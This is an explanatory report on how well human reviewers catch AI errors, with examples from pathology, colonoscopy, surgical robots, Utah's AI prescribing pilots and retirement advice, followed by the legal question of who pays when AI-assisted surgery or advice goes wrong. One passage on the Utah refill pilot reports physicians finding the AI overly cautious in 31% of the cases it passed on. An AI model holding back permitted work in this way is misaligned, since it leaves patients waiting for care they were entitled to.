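Over 10,000 decisions, with e at 1%, c at 70% and f at 1%, the machine makes 100 errors and the reviewer removes 70 of them. But the reviewer also spoils 99 of the 9,900 sound decisions, so the total rises from 100 errors to 129. These figures and those in the table are illustrative. The table keeps the same reviewer and changes only the machine.

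| Machine's error rate | Errors without review | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 700 | 90 | 390 |
| 5% | 500 | 350 | 95 | 245 |
| 1% | 100 | 70 | 99 | 129 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 7 | 100 | 103 |

This reviewer greatly reduces the number of errors when the machine is poor, but increases it when the machine is good. If the machine's error rate were 1%, the reviewer would introduce more errors than they corrected if they spoiled more than about 0.7% of the sound decisions.

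The result can reverse if some errors are more serious than others. If each of the 70 removed errors would have put a patient in hospital, while each of the 99 added errors only leads to an unnecessary blood test, review is clearly worthwhile. Review would be harmful if the reviewer mostly corrected trivial errors and occasionally withheld a drug that someone needed. Anyone who uses the formula therefore needs to know which errors the reviewer catches, as well as how many.

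### Are two better than one?

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings made with it, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of those. They had already been wrong without AI in 81 of the 93, so they switched from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one only 12 times. In 477 readings, they were wrong without AI and correct with it.

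The AI was an excellent assistant, since the counts imply that the pathologists' errors fell from 905 without it to 460 with it. But the pathologists were poor at catching the AI's errors. They avoided at most 27 of its 120 mistakes, or 23%, and reached a wrong diagnosis in about 7% of the readings where its output was right. The AI alone had an error rate of 2.3%, compared with 8.7% for the pathologists who used it. The pathologists might have done better if their job had been specifically to approve or reject its output.

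Trials of chatbots show a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with only conventional resources.

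The model was GPT-4, according to *AI Consilium*, which also covers two later trials. In one, GPT-4 helped physicians make better decisions about patient care, but the physicians took longer and did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. In the other, from 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but physicians working with AI weren't reliably better than the AI alone.

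Written cases give the physician and the model the same facts, which removes the physician's advantage of knowing the patient. The trials are therefore good evidence that a doctor adds little by rereading what the model has already read, but they don't measure what a doctor adds by examining the patient. GPT-4 is also several generations old. If newer models make fewer mistakes, knowledge from outside the written case becomes an even larger part of what the doctor can contribute.

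### Losing the skill to check

People who rely on a machine may gradually become worse at checking it. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these patients before and 22.4% after.

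The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. But it measured what doctors did with real patients. The evidence that trainees might never acquire the skill is weaker. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* bases that warning mostly on opinion pieces and surveys.

The effect on skill may depend on who decides first. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians made the decisions and an AI checked them, marking serious concerns in red. Over time, fewer visits started with a red warning, which suggests the clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes.

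Some clinicians benefited more than others. Among those who responded best, the share of visits that ended with a red warning still in place fell from 20% to zero. Those who left the most warnings unresolved got worse again towards the end of the study, and may have stopped paying attention.

### Reviewers in finance

Direct evidence from retirement finance is limited. The obvious experiment would be to give pension advisers withdrawal plans with known errors and count how many they catch, but the best-known research addresses related questions instead.

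Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became reluctant to use it, even after seeing it forecast better than a person. The forecasts did not involve pensions, but savers could easily behave the same way after a market fall, when a rebalancing program would buy shares and they want to sell.

Overriding an algorithm can improve its results. In 2009, Fildes and colleagues analysed more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies whose staff could adjust the computer's figures. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Staff probably made large changes when they knew something specific, such as a coming promotion, and small ones because they felt they should do something. Similarly, an adviser has a good reason to change a withdrawal plan if a client is seriously ill, but probably not if the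 adviser merely prefers a withdrawal rate of 4.8% to 5%.

An adviser who reviews accounts one at a time could also miss the earlier error, in which software pays 100,000 retirees £15,000 a year instead of £12,000. At two minutes an account, the adviser would need more than 3,300 hours to review them all, and might still approve every one. Someone who looked at the total would see at once that payments had risen by a quarter.

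Mills says that employees of financial firms are becoming approvers and observers, which will require new skills and "a clearer account of what human oversight actually involves". At present, a firm can truthfully tell customers that a human reviews its software even if it doesn't know what share of errors that human catches.

### Why surgery is harder to supervise

The clinicians in these experiments had time to think, while a surgeon who supervises a robot may have almost none. In the rabbit experiment, the cutting current ran for only three to five seconds, so if a surgeon had taken two seconds to notice a mistake and press stop, about half of the cutting would already have been done.

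This sets an upper limit on c, however skilled the surgeon is. If half of a robot's errors are over before anyone can react, a surgeon who catches 70% of the rest catches only 35% overall. Stopping the robot can also do harm, for instance when a clip is half closed on a bleeding artery.

Agler warns that people who interact less with a device may lose track of what it or the patient is doing and so be less able to step in. After watching a robot work for 20 minutes, a surgeon may have to work out which tube its two clips are on, which she would know if she had just placed them herself. The robot may cut in the meantime. Agler also lists the opposite risk, that users distrust the device and reject actions that would have helped. A nervous surgeon might keep interrupting a good robot, which is the surgical equivalent of f.

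Surgeons using the bone-milling robot review its plan in advance, which avoids much of this difficulty because they can take as long as they need. A robot that clips ducts has to make some decisions during the operation, but the surgeon could still approve the target just before each irreversible step, provided the robot waits.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing whether a state can withdraw human review in stages. A state programme lets it temporarily waive certain rules so companies can try out AI. Under an agreement from January 2026, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. In autumn 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne.

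ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review for Nolla. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician checks a sample each week until the pilot ends in October 2027.

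The AI can choose only from treatments that Nolla has approved in advance. It offers creams and other topical products but no tablets, and doesn't handle severe acne. These limits may protect patients more than the reviews do, because they restrict the harm a wrong prescription can do.

If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 patients, the usual 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. For 500 patients it is 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physician catches every error. If the physician catches only 70%, the bounds rise to about 4.2% and 0.9%.

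The weekly samples can reveal much less. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, 1% of them are wrong, and a physician who catches 70% of errors checks 20 at random. The physician has only a 13% chance of finding an error each week. After 12 weeks the chance is about 81%, but by then around 24 patients have received a wrong prescription. If a bad update raised the error rate to 10%, the physician would have a 77% chance of finding an error in the first week. Small random samples are therefore useful for detecting a sudden deterioration, but they often miss rare mistakes.

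Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. Doctronic's results show why such figures should be interpreted carefully. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew. They wanted more information on the other 9%, so a second physician reviewed those cases. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate.

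The second physician therefore overruled about two-thirds of the first one's objections. If the second was right, the first would have delayed about 6% of renewals unnecessarily. That is a far higher f than the 1% in the example above, though each mistake only causes a delay. If the first was right, the 97% figure includes real errors, because it counts a renewal as sound even when one of two doctors objected.

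TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* also reports that physicians considered the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed on. The state welcomed this caution in a new system, while Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it could adjust the AI to approve more cases. That would save some patients a wait, but physicians would see fewer of the doubtful cases.

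According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), further results released in October show that patients made 2,317 renewal requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety. If the AI completed all 13, they make up more than 2% of its completed renewals. Doctronic says there were no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's data for the state.

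The physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so they couldn't notice a fact it never asked about. This removes much of the reason for having them. Some drugs on the list, including one for heart failure, require blood tests for safe use. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, cited by Nonalgorithmic, point out that Doctronic's public materials don't show that the AI has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. If it doesn't, the physicians could agree with all of the AI's decisions even when some were wrong.

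*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging, but as the American College of Physicians says, agreement alone doesn't establish that the AI is safe to use independently.

In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the fact and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This is a reasonable defence of the first phase, but it doesn't apply to the later ones, where the AI acts before anyone reviews the renewal.

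Accounts of those later phases also differ. Nonalgorithmic says that physicians approve the first 250 requests in each group of medicines and review the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a random sample of about 10% after the first 250. Reviewing all 1,000 would normally reveal an error that affects one renewal in 200, but reviewing only 10% of them would miss it about 60% of the time.

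Federal law may limit both pilots. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She also asked whether Nolla's AI is a medical device that needs FDA review.

### Designing a better review

The easiest improvement is probably to require a second opinion before anyone overrides the machine. Of the 10,000 decisions in the example, the first reviewer objects to 169: 70 errors and 99 sound decisions. Suppose a second reviewer with the same abilities looks at only those 169, and the machine's decision stands unless both object. Together they would correct 49 errors and spoil about one sound decision, so the total number of errors would fall from 100 to 52. With the first reviewer alone, it would rise to 129. This assumes that the two reviewers make their mistakes independently, but a confusing case may well mislead both. Where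 an error would be dangerous, the risk may justify letting one objection stop the decision.

Firms and hospitals could also measure c and f directly. Airport security systems insert false images of weapons into baggage scans to check whether staff notice them. A hospital could similarly add known errors to a reviewer's queue, as long as it removed them before they reached a patient. If a reviewer caught 70 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate would probably lie between about 61% and 79%. The hospital could estimate f by also planting decisions known to be sound. Planting errors might also keep reviewers more alert, because they would see errors more often.

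Reviewers need information that the machine lacks, such as a recent blood test or a phone call with the retiree. It also makes sense to check both random cases and cases that staff select for risk. A physician who checks 20 prescriptions a week could take 10 at random and 10 from patients with several illnesses or unusual answers. The random half would still measure the overall error rate, and the other half would be more likely to contain a serious mistake.

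Doctors may benefit more from AI after learning how to use it, according to recent work cited in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Many people recommend that doctors record their own opinion before seeing the machine's, which should make them less likely to accept a wrong answer without thinking. But the 2026 trial in *AI Consilium* found benefits whether the AI's opinion came first or second, so the order may matter less than it seems.

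In surgery, the robot should ask for approval only before the few irreversible steps, and show the surgeon what it is about to cut. For pensions, staff could approve each change to the withdrawal rule and look at its effect on all accounts together, then review individually the case of any retiree whose income would change by more than, say, 10%.

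## Who pays when AI-assisted surgery goes wrong?

Suppose that during a gallbladder removal, a robot shows the surgeon the duct it is about to cut and waits for approval. The software has mistaken the main bile duct for the cystic duct, the short tube that surgeons normally cut. The surgeon approves, the robot cuts, and the patient needs a major repair operation and loses six months' income. No robot on the US market works this way yet, but the patient's lawyers could rely on existing laws.

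A patient injured in AI-assisted surgery could claim against the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer. In the United States, state law governs most such claims, and the patient has to prove something different against each defendant. Courts have few decisions about AI to guide them, partly because most malpractice claims settle out of court, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

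### The surgeon

The patient would sue the surgeon for negligence, and would have to prove that the surgeon fell below the standard of care and that this lapse caused the injury. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent surgeon in the same field would have done. The cut duct doesn't prove negligence by itself, because careful surgeons occasionally injure it too.

Expert witnesses would probably focus on a precaution called the critical view of safety. The surgeon clears away fat and scar tissue until only two tubes visibly enter the gallbladder, and does not cut either tube until then. A surgeon who approved the robot's target without this view would have a weak defence, however the software had labelled the duct. If the surgeon had the view, and other competent surgeons would have made the same mistake, the claim could fail.

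It is less clear how far a competent surgeon may rely on the software. A court would look at the manual, the training and any guidelines from professional bodies, which may not exist for a new product. The standard of care also changes with common practice. If most surgeons came to use duct-recognition software because it prevented injuries, operating without it could become negligent.

Causation is harder to prove if the robot doesn't wait for approval. The patient would have to show that a competent surgeon could have stopped it in time, which may be impossible for a cut that takes a second. A better argument might be that the surgeon should never have turned on automatic mode for a badly inflamed gallbladder.

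### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Jurors would see from the robot's log what the software recommended, and experiments suggest this could affect their verdict. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists accused of missing a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. In the brain case, about 56% sided with the patient when the scenario didn't mention AI. The figure was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, but 73% when the AI had found it.

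AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a later experiment in which 282 people read about a radiologist who rejected an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan only after the warning, and in the other, both before and after it.

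*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of the 142 people who read about a single look (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 who read about two looks (52.9%). Penn State describes participants as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single look, but the counts work out to 41%. With samples of this size, the true gap could plausibly be from 11 to 33 percentage points.

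The experiment can't show whether jurors valued the second look or the fact that the radiologist had formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. Either way, a surgeon might be wise to identify the duct aloud on the recording before the software labels it.

Deciding on treatment is closer to surgery than reading scans is. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting its advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly protect the doctor.

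These results suggest that a surgeon who doubts the software's label faces legal risk either way. If the surgeon overrides the label and injures the patient, the log may show that the label was right. If the surgeon follows it and it is wrong, the patient can argue that the surgeon abandoned independent judgement. But the experiments suggest that following the label will often be legally safer, even when the surgeon has good reason to doubt it.

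Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, says radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because the consequences of being wrong are too serious. Patients then undergo extra scans and tests because of this caution. A gallbladder surgeon might similarly switch to open surgery, which has a longer recovery, to avoid overruling the software on the record. Jurors were more lenient when they learned how often the AI made mistakes, so a defence lawyer would want that figure in evidence.

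Real jurors may behave differently, since they hear from experts, question each other's views and see the injured person. The 282 participants decided only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, but a patient who sues must also prove that the radiologist's error caused the injury.

### The hospital

A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees, such as a technician who sets up the robot's camera wrongly. Many American surgeons are not hospital employees, so the hospital may not be liable for their mistakes. The patient may then have to prove that the hospital was itself negligent, for example by buying an unsuitable system, ignoring staff who reported mislabelled ducts, or letting the surgeon use the robot with too little training.

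The hospital has most of the evidence about these decisions, and many states keep its internal reviews of doctors confidential. The patient must also show that the failure caused the injury. For example, if the surgeon skipped a training session on cleaning the instruments, that would be a lapse by the hospital, but it wouldn't explain why the surgeon approved the wrong duct.

### The manufacturer

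Product liability law offers three main claims against the manufacturer. The details differ between states.

| Claim | What the patient must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The design was unreasonably dangerous and, in many states, a practical and safer alternative existed | The robot could have stopped when the software was unsure, but its designers let it continue |
| Faulty manufacture | The robot differed from the manufacturer's own design | The factory installed a camera out of alignment |
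| Inadequate warning | The manufacturer failed to disclose a danger, and a proper warning would have prevented the injury | The manual didn't mention that the software often mislabels ducts in inflamed tissue |

When a surgical robot's learned program mislabels a duct, the error usually isn't a manufacturing defect, because every robot of that model has the same program and would make the same mistake. The patient would have to argue instead that the design or the warning was defective. Courts have disagreed over whether software sold by itself is a product, but a program built into a robot is easier to treat as part of one.

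The patient may not need to explain why the software chose the wrong duct, which is hard to do when the model is opaque. An expert could run the recorded images through the same version of the software, then test it on hundreds of similar images. If it mislabelled 10% of them and another practical design mislabelled 1%, that would be strong evidence of a defect. The expert would need the recording, the exact version and permission to test it, and the manufacturer may control all three.

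A software update can destroy evidence of a defect. If the manufacturer replaced the software after the operation and kept no working copy of the old version, tests on the new version would reveal little about the one used in the operation. To avoid discouraging repairs, US evidence rules also generally stop a patient from using a later repair to prove that the original product was defective. The patient may sometimes use the update to show that a safer design was possible.

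Statistics about other patients may not prove causation either. In a civil case, the patient has to show that the defect more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose the robot injured the bile duct in 3 of every 1,000 operations before an update and 5 of every 1,000 after it. Two of every five injuries are then due to the update, so the chance that it caused any particular one is only 40%. Every patient relying on statistics alone would lose, even though the update caused two extra injuries per 1,000 operations. The rate would have to more than double, to over 6 in 1,000, for the statistics to be enough. A log showing that the old version would have identified a particular patient's duct correctly could settle the matter more directly.

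### Warning the surgeon and warning the hospital

Under the learned intermediary rule, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. The doctor is expected to know the product and the patient, and to decide what to tell the patient. If the robot's manufacturer had clearly warned surgeons about inflamed tissue, the patient's claim of inadequate warning would probably fail, and the surgeon would have to explain why the warning made no difference. The rule works less well as the machine takes over decisions, because it depends on the doctor exercising independent judgement.

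In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court considered whether a manufacturer that warns the surgeon must also warn the hospital. In September 2008, a surgeon removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a da Vinci robot. It was the surgeon's first unsupervised operation of this kind, after two supervised ones. Intuitive, the manufacturer, had advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index under 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery, and to tilt them steeply head down. Taylor's index was 39, he had had three such surgeries, and the surgeon didn't tilt him steeply because of his weight.

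The operation tore Taylor's rectal wall. He then suffered respiratory failure and could no longer walk without help, and he died about four years later. The surgeon and the hospital settled before trial, which left Intuitive as the only defendant. One of Intuitive's expert witnesses told the jury that the surgeon had been negligent. The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in the warnings and instructions it gave the surgeon.

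The Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge hadn't told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. The hospital decided which surgeons could use the robot, and it needed to know the dangers to set sensible requirements. It had required only two supervised operations, while two other hospitals in the state required three and four. Experts testified that surgeons became confident only after 150 to 250 operations.

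The court also held that strict liability applied to the warnings, so Intuitive could be liable for inadequate warnings even if it had taken reasonable care over them. The jury would have to decide whether they were adequate. Intuitive could still argue that the surgeon's own negligence broke the link between a missing warning and the injury.

The law firm Morrison Foerster called the decision an outlier that courts elsewhere were unlikely to follow. The decision binds only courts applying Washington law, but its reasoning applies well to AI because an update can abruptly change how a robot behaves. A hospital that doesn't know about the change can't retrain its surgeons or delay the installation.

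### When FDA approval blocks a claim

Federal law sometimes prevents a patient from suing a device manufacturer under state law, an effect called preemption. Whether it does depends largely on how the device reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked state-law claims over a balloon catheter that had premarket approval. The FDA had reviewed the catheter's safety and approved its design and label, so a state jury could not use a verdict to require a different design or label.

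In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court let claims proceed over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared through the 510(k) route. A 510(k) clearance mainly establishes that a device is equivalent to an earlier one, so it usually doesn't stop a patient from arguing that the design was unsafe. The law is less settled for De Novo devices, which must meet special federal controls.

Even after a robot receives full approval, a patient can sometimes claim that the manufacturer broke a federal requirement, for instance by departing from the approved design, if state law imposes the same duty. But the patient may need details of the breach before seeing the company's records. In September 2026, a federal judge in Texas dismissed a family's claims over a heart device as preempted and gave them 28 days to amend their complaint, according to Mealey's *Judge Dismisses Case Alleging Defective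 Heart Device Caused Death, Allows Amendment* (2026).

A claim about what a company's representative did may also survive. Crowell & Moring's *Medical Device Lawsuit Watch* (2008) describes *Adkins v. Cytyc*, in which a Virginia court dismissed claims about a device's design, manufacture and labelling but let the patient re-plead a claim that the manufacturer's agent had been negligent. In the bile duct case, the patient could try a similar claim if a representative in the operating room had told the surgeon to trust the software.

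Preemption could make it harder for patients to sue over surgical robots that make more dangerous decisions. A robot that cuts by itself is more likely to need full approval than one that holds a camera, and full approval gives its manufacturer more protection from lawsuits. The stronger evidence required for full approval may make injuries less likely, but it doesn't compensate patients who are still injured.

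### The TruDi reports and lawsuits

The TruDi Navigation System has led to lawsuits over AI in surgery. It shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head, but the surgeons move the instruments themselves. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that TruDi would use machine learning. According to an Acclarent post, the software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks.

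Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* compared reports to the FDA about TruDi before and after the change. In about three years before the change, the agency received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Between late 2021 and November 2025, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, which described injuries to at least 10 people. In most of those cases, TruDi allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

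The number of reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. But the comparison doesn't account for the number of operations. If surgeons had used TruDi nine times as often, reports could have risen this much without any change in the rate of problems. The reports are also unconfirmed, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident. Like the earlier reports on surgical robots, they don't establish what caused an injury.

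Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal event. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but a report that a monitor missed an abnormal rhythm or pause doesn't show which part of the system failed.

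TruDi could also have gone wrong without an AI error. An FDA recall record describes a mismatch between where the tip of a TruDi curette, a scraping instrument, actually was and where the screen showed it. The record lists a cerebrospinal fluid leak and visual impairment among the possible results. Its description of the fault doesn't mention AI, so an investigator would need to distinguish tracking errors from mistakes in the software's map of the anatomy.

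Two patients who had strokes sued in Texas. The same surgeon operated on Erin Ralph's sinuses in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough's in May 2023. Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. Fernihough's suit alleges that Acclarent rushed the technology to market and aimed for only 80% accuracy for some of it. That figure would be hard to interpret without knowing what the company measured, and Reuters couldn't review the supporting material because a court order protects it.

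Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but didn't design or manufacture it. This defence could matter because Texas law often protects a seller that didn't make the product. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says no credible evidence connects TruDi or its AI to any injury. The surgeon received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent between 2014 and 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. His lawyer told Reuters that he couldn't comment.

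Before suing, Ralph sought to question an Acclarent representative under oath and obtain company documents, a request at issue in the Texas Court of Appeals' *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (2024). She didn't know whether to blame the surgeon, the company that monitored her nerves during the operation, or TruDi. The surgeon's records suggested that he hadn't known he was near the carotid artery, and the monitoring equipment had apparently worked. Her lawyer wanted to know who had added the AI and who had checked that it wasn't guessing at the anatomy.

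A trial judge granted the request, but the appeals court reversed the order on 7 June 2024. It held that the claimant hadn't shown that the benefit of questioning the company before a lawsuit outweighed the burden. The time limit for her claim was due to expire two weeks later, so she had to decide whether to sue without the answers. She could seek the same evidence once the lawsuit began, but she would have to pay for a product liability case before knowing whether the product was at fault.

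Her lawyer also feared that federal law would preempt the claim. That risk was probably modest, because sinus navigation systems generally reach the market through 510(k) clearance.

Both lawsuits were ongoing when Reuters published its investigation in February 2026, and no court had found that the AI caused either stroke. Later that month, Integra LifeSciences did not include them among the cases it described individually in the *Commitments and Contingencies* section of its annual filing. It said management considered the company's legal matters adequately insured, otherwise indemnified, or unlikely to materially affect its finances.

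### Europe's new product liability law

The EU is making some of this evidence easier to get. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 law still covers older ones. The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

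Once a patient has sued and presented a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

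Under the directive, if technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the patient may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the manufacturer has to rebut the presumption. In the bile duct case, an expert might show that the software mislabels many similar images without being able to explain why it failed on this patient.

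Under the directive, a manufacturer can't escape liability by arguing that a defect arose after sale if the defect was caused by its own software update or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. It can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict that defence. Approval under Europe's device rules doesn't block a claim the way full FDA approval can.

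The directive doesn't cover a surgeon's or hospital's negligence. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped patients with negligence claims. For example, if a hospital had negligently ignored the instructions for an AI system, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that this led to the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and withdrew it that October. A patient whose surgeon misused a sound product therefore still depends on national negligence law, which differs between member states.

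### What malpractice insurance covers

US malpractice policies generally cover claims about a doctor's professional services without mentioning AI. A surgeon who negligently approved the wrong duct would probably be covered, because approving the target is part of the surgeon's professional work. Policies often exclude work outside the doctor's licence, and some exclude experimental procedures. An insurer might use one of these exclusions to dispute a claim if the surgeon had turned on an automatic mode that the FDA hadn't authorised.

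Insurers have moved faster to exclude AI from other business policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Those policies cover accidents such as a visitor's fall but usually not malpractice, so the exclusions don't directly affect a surgeon's malpractice policy. They could matter more to a clinic that offers patients a chatbot and assumes its general liability policy covers harm caused by the chatbot's answers. A few insurers, including Munich Re, sell separate cover for AI that performs worse than promised.

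Malpractice coverage can also be too small. A common US policy pays up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year. If a jury valued the bile duct injury at $2 million and held the surgeon 60% responsible, the surgeon's share would be $1.2 million, or $200,000 more than the policy pays. The manufacturer would owe the other $800,000. If federal law blocked the claim against the manufacturer, state law would determine whether the surgeon had to pay that share too or the patient went without it.

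A hospital that compensates a patient may try to recover the money from its software supplier, but the contract can limit how much it gets back. Suppliers often cap their liability at one year's fees. If a hospital pays $50,000 a year for duct-recognition software and then pays a patient $1 million, it might recover no more than $50,000.

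## Who pays when automated retirement advice goes wrong?

Suppose three people retire at 67 with £300,000 each (or $300,000 in the United States). All three tell the software they use for advice that they have no other savings and couldn't cope with a large loss. It recommends that each withdraw 15,000 a year and keep 80% of the money in shares, when a competent adviser would have suggested 12,000 and 40%. Share prices then fall by a quarter. The first person got the advice from a registered robo-adviser, the second from a tool in an employer's pension plan, and the third from a general-purpose chatbot.

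The retirees have the same bad plan and the same losses, but very different chances of compensation.

| Source of the plan | Who owes the retiree a duty | Main routes in the US | Main routes in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-adviser | The firm | Arbitration or a state-law claim | A complaint to the firm, then the Financial Ombudsman Service; the compensation scheme if the firm has collapsed |
| Employer's pension plan | The plan's fiduciaries (US); the trustees or the pension provider (UK) | A lawsuit under federal pension law | The Pensions Ombudsman or the Financial Ombudsman Service, depending on the type of plan |
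| General-purpose chatbot | Usually nobody, beyond ordinary consumer and contract law | A lawsuit or arbitration against the chatbot company | A lawsuit against the chatbot company |

### The robo-adviser's client

In the US, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 makes the robo-adviser a fiduciary. The Supreme Court held in *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979) that clients can sue under the Act to cancel the contract and recover their fees, but not to claim damages for investment losses. If the firm charged 0.25%, the annual fee on $300,000 would be only $750.

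To recover the losses, the client would normally claim negligence or breach of fiduciary duty under state law. An SEC office estimated in 2023 that about 61% of registered advisers with retail clients required private arbitration of such claims in their contracts. An arbitrator can award full damages, but the client may have to pay for an expert to examine the software, and the decision sets no precedent for other clients with the same plan.

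In the UK, a robo-adviser must follow the FCA's rules on suitable advice and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The client first complains to the firm, which usually has eight weeks to reply. After that, the client can take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, and if the client accepts the decision, the firm must pay any award. The maximum award was £445,000 for complaints that reached the ombudsman in the year to March 2026, and it rises with inflation.

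Customers can't sue a firm just for breaching the Consumer Duty, but the ombudsman takes the Duty into account. If the firm has gone out of business, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme can pay instead, up to a limit that the FCA set at £85,000 for investment advice in 2019. A levy on other financial firms funds the scheme.

### The member of an employer's plan

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) covers most US workplace retirement plans. The people who run a plan, often a committee of the employer's staff, must act prudently and loyally towards its members. If they don't, they are personally liable for the resulting losses. Since the Supreme Court decided *LaRue v. DeWolff, Boberg & Associates* in 2008, members have been able to sue over losses in their own accounts. ERISA generally displaces state-law claims and doesn't provide punitive damages.

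A member can't win a lawsuit just by showing that the AI gave them a bad plan. Bloomberg Government's *How Will AI Shock Retirement Plans and Their Fiduciaries?* (2026) cites lawyers who expect lawsuits to focus on whether a committee followed a documented process for evaluating AI. A committee that compared several suppliers, tested the tool on sample retirees and kept monitoring it would have a good defence, even if the tool later gave one member a terrible plan. Fiduciaries may soon get more protection. Law360's *4 Benefits Policy Issues To Watch In 2026's 2nd Half* reports that the Department of Labor was finalising a safe harbour for selecting 401(k) investments.

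The member could then try the company that supplied the tool. If it controls the member's investments, it is normally a fiduciary. If it only makes recommendations, the answer depends on a five-part test from 1975, which Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* summarises. A company is a fiduciary only if it:

- gives investment advice;
- gives it regularly;
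- has a mutual agreement or understanding with the recipient about the advice;
- expects the advice to be the primary basis for investment decisions;
- bases the advice on the plan's particular needs.

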